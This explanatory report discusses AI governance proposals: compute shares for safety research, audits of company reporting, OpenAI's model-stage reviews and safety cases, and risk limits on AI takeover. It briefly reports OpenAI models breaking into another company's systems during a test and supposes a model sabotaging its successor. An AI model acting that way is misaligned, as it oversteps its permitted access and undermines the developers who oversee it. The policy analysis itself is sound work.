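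The AI Futures Project would avoid having to classify projects as safety or capability research by making companies publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The group would start with a minimum share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies wasted all of it, and raise the minimum once the system worked. Its members admit that a company may keep its newest methods out of experiments it has to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to its best models.

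Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is reliable enough to enforce a slowdown, since companies would have a strong reason to misreport. They think auditors could use additional checks to limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure. If this means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 20% for capability research might be using 26%. That would still be far below 66%, so the audit could confirm a large cut. It would be much less useful for enforcing the AI Futures Project's limit of 5%, because the true figure could be more than twice that. It also couldn't reliably distinguish a company that gave safety 4% of its compute from one that gave it 8%.

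Auditors may also learn more than they can publish. The evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement for the rest. A single compute share should be easier to publish than such evidence.

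### Reviewing a model before its next stage

AI companies' case-by-case reviews are mostly of models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the company keeps the model in an isolated computer environment. It then tests the model's alignment and watches it closely while staff use it. After public release, it also has to guard against misuse by customers. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves to the next stage.

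OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those that aviation and nuclear engineers prepare. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that AI developers would struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear engineering. But it says developers should have to produce some structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

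Companies sometimes stop work because of what they find. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Constantin gives two reasons. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems during a test in July. Then, on 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk under the company's own rules. Case-by-case review should work best for a specific project with a specific danger, as Astra was, but OpenAI found the danger only after training the model, much as a virologist may discover an unexpected trait only after making the altered virus.

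The company that wants to use a model also decides whether it is safe enough. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which the company has been rewriting since August 2026, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends removing the leaders' power to overrule the group. The same problem arose in pathogen research when the agency funding a project also decided whether an outside panel would review it.

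Until recently, OpenAI's written rules also focused on release. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies the formal risk assessment to released models and only some of the models that staff use. But a model that is never released can still speed up capability research by helping staff do it. The November review, which takes place before staff use a model, partly fills this gap.

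In all of these reviews, reviewers see a research idea, such as a cheaper way to train models, only as part of a finished model, and they ask whether that model is safe to use. If it is, the company can use the method for every later model, and rivals may eventually copy it. The company could therefore speed up the whole field even if it passed every review honestly.

The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run system of risk reviews would be better than fixed compute shares, because the danger of the work matters, not its speed. A company that caught a model trying to sabotage its successor should withdraw the model, but a compute cap would only slow the company's work on it. Unlike a cap, reviews also reward a company for choosing a safer but more expensive design.

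In its version, outside assessors would have access like an employee's and would estimate each company's risk in advance. For example, the government might forbid any company to exceed a 1% chance of an irreversible AI takeover each month. If three companies stayed at that limit for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%. The AI Futures Project calls the limit enormously high and doubts that companies could easily meet it.

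Estimates like these are open to dispute, and companies would press the assessors to find their models safe. A hostile government could also use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. An auditor who counts chips has less discretion, and a compute rule applies to every company equally. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends compute shares as an earlier step, while the assessors gain experience.

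### Whether limits on compute would slow research

A cap on compute may do little if researchers can find good ideas with small experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements in training methods used in two well-known AI models and estimated how much compute each improvement took to develop. He concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to hold back this kind of progress much. He also found that, among improvements that needed substantial compute, the amount required doubled each year, so a cap might matter more over time.

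More recent evidence gives compute a larger role. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half once one allows for the extra research compute that Anthropic had reason to add as AI made its staff more productive. He uses a formula in which progress in software is proportional to

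(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

By this formula, capping research compute at 20% of the total, down from 66%, would slow progress by about 42% if human and AI labour stayed the same. Some of that labour comes from AI systems running on the same chips, so the real effect could be larger.

### When one company holds back alone

A company that moves compute from capability to safety, or holds a model back after a review, may lose customers and staff to a less careful rival without making the world much safer. Past behaviour suggests that companies take this risk seriously. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and that some made the promise depend on what competitors did.

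Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can also spread good behaviour. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that are easy to copy, but a company would find it hard to give up half of its research compute. Amodei also admits that the method works best for a leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He now wants laws that would limit the pace of AI for everyone.

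A law that set the same percentages for every company would remove much of the disadvantage. If two companies both cut capability research to 20% of compute, the one with twice as many chips still does twice as much of it, so their relative positions don't change. Common standards for project reviews could have a similar effect. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has suggested thresholds that no developer should cross without showing that its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass the check.

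Competition is also less of a problem if the company takes the compute from serving customers. In Gan's calculation, a company can cut the risk from 75% to 51% this way without delaying its capability research. But it would earn less, leaving it with less money for chips than a rival that kept its customers. Gan leaves this out by treating the company's chip supply as fixed.

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. That would leave time for a temporary slowdown. The group also says that American companies could not yet stop a foreign government from stealing their best models, so racing ahead might help China too. The one-year estimate is a judgement,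 so a government that relied on it to slow its companies would need to watch Chinese progress closely.

Rules for a few companies would also leave out most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. This matters less while those companies remain far ahead of everyone else, and their share may grow.

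The compute that a cap frees could also return to capability research later. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises an international plan from the AI Futures Project that would pause software progress while countries built many more chips. If the agreement collapsed, companies could turn all that hardware to capability research at once, and progress might be faster than if nobody had paused. The same could happen on a smaller scale at a company that had moved half of its compute to customers. The AI Futures Project considers the danger less serious for a domestic slowdown, because it expects one to last only about a year, leaving less time for spare chips to build up.
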